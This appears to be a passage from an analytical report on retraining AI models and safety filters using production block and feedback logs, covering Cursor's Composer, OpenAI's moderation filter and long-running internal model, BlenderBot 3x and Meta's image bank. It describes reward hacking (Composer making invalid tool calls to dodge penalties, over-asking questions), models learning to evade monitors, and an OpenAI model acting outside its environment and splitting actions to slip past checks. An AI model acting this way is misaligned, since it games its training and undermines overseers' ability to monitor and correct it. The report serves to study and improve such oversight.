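- With the boundary term alone and ShieldGemma, a smaller filter, the 7-billion model's harmfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but its helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.
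- A different reinforcement learning algorithm produced no significant change in either score.
- When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the models trained on the boundary term alone, harmfulness still fell for all four, but helpfulness rose only for the largest.

The reduction in harmfulness is thus better supported than the gain in helpfulness.

These figures don't show how the base models changed. After training, 97% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to jailbreaks scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, up from 87%, but that figure doesn't separate the low scores from the high ones. On harmful questions, the harmfulness of the model and filter together fell from 0.42 to 0.09, and their helpfulness fell from 2.87 to 2.69. More refusals by the model or more blocks by the filter could explain these drops.

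In another experiment, Ball and Haupt first classified each prompt and, for unsafe prompts, rewarded answers that scored as more unsafe, so that the filter could catch them more easily. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the number of filtered answers rose from 33 to 305. Average harmfulness still nearly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.27, because the filter missed some of the answers, including one that gave tips for cheating on a math exam.

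This is good evidence that a developer shouldn't rely on the filter to catch whatever the base model learns to produce. Boundary Guidance doesn't reward unsafe answers this directly, and its results are much better. But Ball and Haupt did not grade the trained models' answers with the filter off, or test the models with a different filter from the one used in training. In control tasks, some models trained behind a filter performed far worse without it, so good results for a model and filter together don't show whether the model itself has learned to be safe.

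### What Cursor's model learned from live users

A company that retrains on live use can see such problems develop, as Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported in March 2026. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. Cursor releases a version, turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

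Composer often makes tool calls, which are requests to another program to do something such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally dropped a record from training if its tool call was invalid. The model then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

Suppose a task has a 20% chance of success, and training gives a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. An honest attempt gets −0.6 on average. An invalid call leaves no record, so it gets 0, and the model does better by making one. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples. In this example, an invalid call would then get −1, and the honest attempt would be the better choice.

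The second problem was harder to define. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor couldn't penalize every question, since asking is the right response to an ambiguous request. But the reward never discouraged asking too many questions, and without intervention the share of interactions with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward until the editing rate stabilized.

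An intervention log can contain similar gaps. A developer might discard every session that the filter ended early, since the task was never finished. Failures that end in a block would then disappear from the training data, while other failures would still count against the model. Keeping those sessions and labeling how each one ended would close this gap.

Cursor tested the overall method by giving different users different versions of the model, and it reports gains. The rate at which Composer's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The company was reporting on its own product and gave no margins of error. Its account of the failures is still useful evidence, since it had little reason to invent them.

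Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is easier to discover with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it. That seems right for broken edits, but the argument is less convincing for safety. Cursor's signal was user satisfaction, and a user may be pleased with an agent that skips a security check to finish sooner.

### Keeping some signals out of training

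Training against a monitor can teach a model to hide what the monitor looks for. One response is to keep at least one source of evidence out of training and use it only to discover problems.

OpenAI says it does this with the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought under the guidelines, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring. Graders should still penalize attempts to exploit the test environment. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning,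 not deployment.

This rule has proved hard to follow. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines how OpenAI mistakenly gave graders for several models access to the chain of thought. OpenAI found no clear damage to its ability to monitor the models, and the outside reviewer mostly agreed. Anthropic made the same mistake with several models, including Opus 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic relied little on monitoring the chain of thought in its safety case, so preventing the mistake was not a top priority.

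A signal can also enter training indirectly. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that draws the fewest alerts from a monitor kept out of training. If all ten misbehave equally often, the developer has chosen the version whose misbehavior the monitor misses most often. Using the monitor to find the cause of a problem is safer than using its alert count to choose which version to release. Cursor did something similar when it investigated a falling editing rate and found a fault in the reward.

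A developer who keeps a monitor's flagged runs out of training may lose the best examples of what the model should stop doing. A developer with two monitors could train on the alerts from one and use the other only to check the result. The check would be weak if both monitors had learned from the same labels, since they would probably miss the same things.

In the example with 18 alerts, we don't know what share of bad runs the monitor still catches. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company measures something close to this, called monitorability, both during training and before deployment. Monitorability is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the company's checks also include audits of internal traffic and tests on recorded incidents and simulated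 attacks.

### A test with the filter on and off

A developer can test whether the model learned to be safe or only to avoid the filter by running the old and new base models on the same tasks, each with and without the same filter. OpenAI replayed earlier incidents from its long-running model to test new safeguards, so the results are evidence about the filter, not about whether retraining made the model safer.

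Suppose the old model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 test tasks with the filter off, and 10 bad runs get through with the filter on. The table shows three possible results for the new model.

| Effect of retraining | Bad runs, filter off | Bad runs that get through, filter on | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model became safer | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| The model learned to avoid the filter | 100 | 82 | 18 |
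| The model's bad runs became more frequent but more obvious | 120 | 2 | 118 |

The filter-off column measures the base model, and the filter-on column measures the model and filter together. With the filter on, the top and bottom rows look identical to users, but the model in the bottom row would be far more dangerous if the filter failed. A developer who looked only at alerts would confuse the top row with the middle one.

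When the model gives a single answer, the same outputs can fill both columns, because the filter acts after the model has finished writing. Ball and Haupt could fill in the missing column by having their judge grade the unfiltered text. Agents need separate runs with the filter on and off, because a block changes what the agent does next. The filter-off runs should take place in an isolated copy of the working environment.

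Neither the detector nor the human reviewers used to judge the results should have had a role in training. The detector can miss some bad runs, as long as it catches the same share from each model. If it catches 80% and retraining cuts bad runs from 100 to 20, the number it flags will fall from 80 to 16. If the model has only learned to avoid the filter and still produces 100 bad runs, the number will stay at 80. But if the detector misses the same kinds of bad runs as the filter, the number will fall in both cases. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of unflagged runs, without knowing which model produced each one.

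A developer would need about 135 reviewed runs per model to distinguish a bad-run rate of 10% from one of 2%, according to the standard formula for comparing two rates. On ordinary traffic, where the rates might be 1% and 0.2%, the number rises to about 1,460. Difficult test tasks reduce the number of runs needed, but the model may recognize them as tests and behave differently. The OpenAI guidelines recommend tracking how often that happens. Tasks copied from real sessions would reduce this risk.

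The tasks should include plenty of harmless ones, and reviewers should record whether the model completed them. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything or asks questions instead of working would look perfectly safe.

OpenAI has begun to give outsiders some of the access that such a test needs. The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements the company signed with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will receive model versions from different stages of training, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. It will examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to subvert oversight and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information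 from its published reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavorable. thezvi considers the assessors good choices but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised.

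## What has happened where deployed systems reused their filter data?

Companies rarely publish what they do with their filters' records, and the most detailed accounts are several years old. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI retrained a moderation filter on samples of live traffic. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that Meta opened to the public, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta retrained both the chatbot and its filter on the resulting conversations. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers a model OpenAI trained partly on answers users had flagged. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, investigated a wrong entry in a block list. The table also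 includes OpenAI's 2026 account of its long-running model.

| System | What was logged | What it changed | What was measured | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter, 2022 | Samples of live traffic, labeled by people | Filter | Detection of each kind of harm | Markov and colleagues, at OpenAI |
| BlenderBot 3 and 3x, 2022–23 | Public conversations and users' ratings | Filter and base model | Filter accuracy; share of good and inappropriate replies | Xu and colleagues, at Meta |
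| GPT-4, 2023 | Answers that users flagged as untrue | Base model | Factual accuracy of the finished model | OpenAI |
| Long-running internal model, 2026 | Failures during internal use | Tests, base model and monitor | Replay of a small set of cases, without rates | OpenAI |
| Meta's image-matching bank, 2022 | Reviewers' decisions on images | Block list | Number of appeals and share that succeeded | Oversight Board |

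Every row but the last comes from a developer reporting on its own product, as do the accounts of Stripe's released payments and Cursor's training on live use.

### Choosing what people label

OpenAI's moderation filter screened for sexual, hateful and violent text, self-harm and harassment, and scored three of the most severe subcategories separately. Some of this content is very rare. In one sample of users' prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, or about four and two in every 10,000 prompts.

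To find more examples, Markov and colleagues drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal details and scored everything with the current filter. They then picked some texts for people to label at random, some because the filter's score was above a threshold, and some because the score was close to 0.5, where the filter was least certain.

Here the filter's score determines what people read, but people assign the labels. A wrong verdict from the filter wastes some labeling time but isn't treated as a correct label in the next training set. Only the random picks can catch harm that the filter confidently scores as safe, so they are important even if they turn up few harmful examples.

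The team compared this method with purely random selection. Each version started from 6,000 labeled public examples. In each of three rounds, the filter scored 500,000 texts from live traffic, and the team had about 2,000 of them labeled. About 40% of the texts picked by the combined method were undesired, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For hateful threats, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%. At those rates, 6,000 labels would yield about 40 examples instead of two. The combined method also improved the filter more than random selection did in every category.

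A separate experiment measured the effect of adding labeled traffic to other training data. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which are higher when a filter finds rare harms with few false alarms. A perfect filter scores 1.

| Training data | Self-harm | Hate | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.063 | 0.417 | 0.490 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.086 | 0.551 | 0.532 |
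| The same plus 60,000 labeled texts from live traffic | 0.621 | 0.843 | 0.640 |

The last step added fewer examples than the one before it but helped far more, so the data's source seems to have mattered more than the amount. The test texts also came from live traffic, which favors a filter trained on that traffic. That is a fair test of what OpenAI wanted, but it doesn't show that the filter would do as well on another product.

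People make labeling errors too, and OpenAI's audits could miss some of them. For each category, auditors rechecked ten texts that labelers had marked as undesired and ten that the filter had scored above 50%. The second group was meant to reveal harm that the labelers had missed, but a kind of harm that the filter also missed would pass the audit. The filter also had some of the biases that later studies found in Perspective. An early version confidently scored the phrase "black women" as hateful. Training on contrasting examples reduced this problem, but the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score. Only about 5% of the training texts were in languages other than English.

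OpenAI still uses small classifiers to select the content that its internal model Safety Reasoner assesses, because Safety Reasoner is slow and expensive to run. OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that classifies text according to a written policy, describes Safety Reasoner as that model's internal counterpart. If OpenAI trained a filter on Safety Reasoner's labels, they would be better than the small classifiers' own, but they would exist only for content that those classifiers had selected.

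OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) mentions retraining a safety classifier using collected feedback. This again changes the filter, not the model that generates the images.

### Counting confirmed alerts

OpenAI launched a newer image classifier on November 16, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). It detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including images that no database of known material contains. Reviewers checked its alerts on images from live use and confirmed 72% as previously unknown abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. This review directly measured the classifier's precision on real traffic, which few developers publish for any filter.

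Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* adds that the classifier could cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones as OpenAI's existing system. False alarms would fall by more than 48%, because that figure covers all flagged images. If both figures applied to the same traffic, the new classifier would flag 520 images for every 1,000 the old system flagged. About 374 of them would be abusive, and false alarms would drop from 626 to 146. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures may come from different tests.

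Neither figure measures how many abusive images both systems miss. If OpenAI trains the next version on confirmed and rejected alerts, it will correct the false positives, but the data will not include the false negatives.

### A chatbot that learned from the public

BlenderBot 3 had 175 billion parameters and ran on a website open to adults in the United States. A safety classifier and a keyword list checked each reply. If either flagged a reply, the bot changed the subject, which this report calls a redirect. The same checks ran on users' messages. Users could mark a reply as good or bad and choose a reason, such as "rude" or "off topic".

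Many users tried to provoke the bot. Xu and colleagues analyzed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months, and called a conversation adversarial if the deployed classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter met that definition. Paid crowdworkers judged 23% of the users' messages in those conversations inappropriate, compared with 2.4% of the bot's. In the other conversations, the figures were 4.8% and 0.6%.

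User reports were a poor record of harm. Users marked about 0.1% of the bot's replies as inappropriate, while crowdworkers found about 1.1% inappropriate. Crowdworkers also reviewed the replies users had marked, and rated 46% of them as good. So even if all the other reports were correct, users had found only about one in twenty of the inappropriate replies.

Crowdworkers' more careful labels were much more useful per item than users' ratings. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model, here a classifier that predicts whether people would call a reply good or bad. It was right 80.7% of the time when trained on users' ratings, from a set of about 94,000, and 88.8% when trained on crowdworkers' ratings, from a set about a quarter of that size. Combining the two, after removing suspicious users, raised accuracy only to 89.2%.

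#### Removing hostile users

Some users gave false ratings on purpose. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), a companion study by Ju and colleagues, measures how false labels affect a safety classifier. With honest labels, the classifier made errors on 4% of test messages. When half the people supplying labels were "trolls" who reversed them, the error rate rose to 31%. Removing every troll would have lowered it only to 8%, because the classifier would then have had less data to learn from.

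Shuster and colleagues report that the best practical method reached 12%. It combined a trust score for each person, based on all their labels, with a check on each label. Checking each label without considering who supplied it reached 19%. Most of the damage on this benchmark was therefore avoidable.

The trust score depends on how often a person's labels disagree with the predictions of a model trained on other people's labels. This works when the disagreement is malicious, but the method could also remove speakers of a dialect that most labelers misread, because they would often disagree with the model too. Neither publication reports how often this happened. A developer could check by having people from the affected group review a sample of the users the method removed.

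#### What retraining did to the filter

Xu and colleagues then retrained the safety classifier with labeled messages from the public conversations. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall for unsafe messages on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test messages | Old filter | Retrained filter |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversations with BlenderBot 3 | 51.4 | 98.4 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 80.5 | 80.5 |
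| Wikipedia comments | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| Build-It Break-It Fix-It, adversarial | 86.2 | 78.7 |
| Build-It Break-It Fix-It, standard | 93.6 | 93.8 |

The jump from 51 to 98 is less impressive than it looks. The old filter was running when users had these conversations, so the unsafe replies in them are ones it had failed to catch. Any filter would score badly on its own misses. The result is good evidence that the new version learned to recognize those failures, but weaker evidence that it is better overall. Xu and colleagues describe results on the public datasets as unaffected, but the score on one adversarial set fell by 7.5 points.

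A filter with an F1 of 98 can also block many messages wrongly in live use. If half the test messages were unsafe and the filter had equal precision and recall, it would flag about 1.6% of the safe messages. On live traffic where 1.1% of replies are inappropriate, only about 41% of its interventions would be correct.

#### What retraining did to the chatbot

The reward model and the new filter labeled the bot's past replies as good or bad. Ordinary fine-tuning made the good ones more likely. For the bad ones, the team used a method called the Cringe loss. At each token of a bad reply, this method picks another token to which the model assigns a high probability and trains the model to make that token more likely than the original. The retrained model then wrote new replies, the same tools labeled those, and training continued. Meta named the model produced after three rounds BlenderBot 3x.

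Crowdworkers rated replies from each version in 213 conversations whose context was safe.

| Version | Good replies | Inappropriate replies |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 85.3% | 1.3% |
| After one round | 88.7% | 1.3% |
| After two rounds | 90.9% | 0.6% |
| After three rounds | 94.4% | 0.4% |

People stepped in between rounds, so the steady improvement does not show that such a loop corrects itself. An error analysis showed that the reward model was missing some poor replies, so the team added rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation. They also began accepting labels only when the probability was above 80%. Without these changes, the reward model could have kept approving the same poor replies.

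Members of the public also tried both versions, in 957 conversations altogether. They liked 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's replies and marked 0.07% as inappropriate, compared with 2.12% and 0.15% for the original. Both versions ran behind the retrained filter, so the difference should come from the chatbot. But users reported very few inappropriate replies, about four from BlenderBot 3x and nine from the original if the conversations were of usual length and split evenly.

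### Teaching the chatbot when to change the subject

Xu and colleagues tested several additions to a 3-billion-parameter version of the chatbot and found that training on good and bad replies in general did not make it safer in hostile conversations. The table's second column gives the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations, and the third gives the share of replies that the reward model classified as good.

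| Training | Safe replies | Good replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.2% | 83.3% |
| Good and bad replies of every kind | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| Also avoid known unsafe replies | 64.8% | 71.3% |
| Also copy one stock reply after unsafe context | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| Also copy varied replies that name the topic | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| Also avoid those varied replies in safe conversations | 99.6% | 90.4% |

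Each row from the third onward adds something to the training in the second row, and the last row also keeps the varied replies from the row above it. When the model learned only what to avoid, it often produced incoherent text, apparently because it had no examples of what to write instead. Training on the single stock reply made it change the subject almost everywhere. Varied replies helped because the model could connect them to particular topics, and adding counterexamples from safe conversations restored the rest of the quality.

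This is the best support from a deployed system for the earlier argument about one-sided preference pairs. Reviewed false positives would provide the same kind of counterexample, and would be harder and more useful examples than ordinary safe conversations.

The safety figures warrant some caution because the retrained classifier picked the unsafe replies for training and then judged whether the trained models were safe. A model that had learned only to satisfy this classifier would also have scored above 99%. Crowdworkers did not rate these smaller versions.

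### Answers that users flagged

OpenAI used a similar signal for factual mistakes. It gathered ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and collected labeled comparisons to train GPT-4's reward models. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on nine internal tests of factual accuracy.

Little of this can be confidently credited to the flags, since GPT-4 was a new model in many other ways. On TruthfulQA, a public test of common misconceptions, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before reinforcement learning from human feedback and much better afterwards. So training on human judgments helped, but the flagged answers were only one part of that training. The flags were also complaints about facts rather than interventions by a filter.

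### Failures turned into tests

The long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 is the nearest recent case to a full cycle. It had sometimes acted outside the limits of its working environment, or got around a check by splitting an action into several steps that each looked acceptable. A log of single blocked commands would have recorded such failures badly or not at all, so the new tests and monitor covered whole runs.

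Before restoring limited internal access, OpenAI reran the model with the new safeguards in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI gives neither the number of situations nor the share that the safeguards caught. The number matters because a small sample leaves the miss rate uncertain. If the replay had produced 20 severe failures and the monitor had caught all 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. The replays also could not be exact, because the model makes different choices from run to run and OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment perfectly. A replay that triggered no safeguard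 might therefore mean that the model did not misbehave that time.

Another problem is that the new safeguards were tested on the same incidents that prompted them. They should catch those incidents, just as a repaired program should pass the test that exposed its bug, but previously unseen kinds of failure would be a harder test.

The redesigned monitor can also produce labels. When it pauses a session, the user examines the run and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. If OpenAI used these user decisions for the tuning, the quality of the labels would depend on how carefully users examined the runs. Claude Code users approve routine prompts at high rates, which is a reason to have someone recheck a sample of the decisions.

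### One wrong entry in a block list

Meta's Media Matching Service banks store digital fingerprints of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules. When a post matches a fingerprint, the system can remove it without another human decision. The effect is like an extreme form of training on past verdicts, although no model is trained. A wrong label in a bank applies in full to every copy of the image, while the influence of a wrong label in a classifier's training set is diluted by thousands of others.

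In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that altered the national police crest to show officers beating someone. A reviewer's mistaken decision later added the cartoon to a bank of images to remove, and in January 2022, 16 months after the post went up, the system matched it to the bank and removed it. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* explains that banks can scan old posts as well as new ones. The user appealed, but a second review upheld the removal under a different rule.

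In total, 215 users appealed against removals of the cartoon, and Meta's reviewers correctly reversed the removal in about 210 cases (98%). Each reversal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, so Meta's system kept removing other copies. Meta took the cartoon out of the bank and restored the other posts only after the Oversight Board had selected the case.

The same failure could easily occur in an intervention log. A user appeals, a reviewer overturns the block, and the support system records the result, but the training set keeps the example's original label. To prevent this, a developer has to link each overturned verdict to every training example, test case and block-list entry that came from it.

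The Board made three recommendations. It asked Meta to recheck banked content when appeals were frequent and often successful, to set time limits for removing wrong entries, and to publish error rates for each policy. By June 2023, Meta had described the following measures, some of them already running in certain banks:

- Automated alerts notice sudden rises in appeals and send the content to reviewers.
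- A "circuit breaker" suspends an entry after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of the total.
- Reviewers move content that turns out to be harmless into an "ignore" bank, so that it is not removed again.
- For some established banks, teams pull out entries with a high rate of appeals within 48 hours.

These repairs are sensible, and the circuit breaker would probably have stopped the cartoon's removal early. But they depend on people appealing, and an image that only a few people post may never get enough appeals to trigger them, even if the entry is clearly wrong.

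Meta refused the third recommendation. It argued that error rates for single banks could mislead, because a later stage of moderation may correct an earlier one. This is a fair point about how to interpret the rates, but in the cartoon case the later stages corrected posts without correcting the bank. Meta said that it evaluates the banks internally, but the Board found that Meta did not measure their accuracy for specific policies. Without published figures, nobody outside Meta can tell how common mistaken entries are.

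AI companies use similar lists. OpenAI matches uploads against fingerprints of known child abuse images, which come from its own child safety team and from the library of Thorn, a child-protection organization. A mistaken entry in this kind of list also affects every copy of that image, though few people would want the list to be lenient.

### Which conversations enter training

The consumer terms that Anthropic introduced in 2025 let users opt out of training, except for conversations flagged for safety review. The company could still use those for safety research and to improve its detection of harmful content.

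Without such an exception, anyone planning harm could keep their conversations out of the data by changing a setting. But the exception also raises the share of flagged responses in the training set. In the hypothetical system with one million responses, the filter flagged 1.9%. If 30% of users opt out, their flagged responses stay in the data and their other responses are removed, so the flagged share rises to 2.7%. For a profession in which 80% opt out, perhaps because its work is confidential, the share would be 8.8%, even though the filter flagged its members' responses at the same rate as everyone else's. A filter trained on this data without correction could learn to treat the subjects they discuss as dangerous.

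Stripe's weighting for released payments would correct this by counting each unflagged response from that profession five times. The correction assumes that people who opt out ask much the same things as those who don't, which is doubtful for lawyers or doctors with confidential cases.

In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors read the user's prompt, summarize what the user seems to want, then rate and criticize several answers. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

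The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI runs a filter to remove personal details but acknowledges that some get through. The contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's earlier requests, which could help them recognize a harmless request but considerably reduces the user's privacy.

This work is separate from OpenAI's safety reviews, and contractors are instructed to pass on any task that raises a safety concern. It therefore produces many human judgments that don't come from a safety filter, but they mostly concern tone and helpfulness. The doubtful cases, where independent labels would be most useful, go to someone else. Cox does not report what happens to them next or whether those later decisions reach the training data.

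### How close BlenderBot 3x comes to a full measurement

To judge retraining on production blocks, a reader would want to see the base model's behavior before and after, and the filter's false positives and false negatives over the same period. Of the cases in the table, BlenderBot 3x comes closest to providing this. Meta retrained both the chatbot and its filter on public conversations, had people rate the chatbot after each round, and published scores for the old and new filters.

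The experiment's main limitation is that it can't show what happens when wrongly blocked replies become examples of harm. When the filter blocked a reply, the user saw a change of subject instead, so the unsafe replies in the conversations were the ones the filter had missed. The chatbot therefore learned very little from the filter's blocks. Meta also replaced the filter only once, which is too few times to show whether errors grow or fade from version to version. A single F1 score does not separate wrong blocks from missed harms.

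OpenAI's account of the long-running model covers more of the steps that matter for current agents, including real incidents, further training and a replay. It does not include a count of the retrained model's bad runs with the monitor off, or a false alarm rate. OpenAI tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which suggests that false alarms were common enough to be a nuisance.
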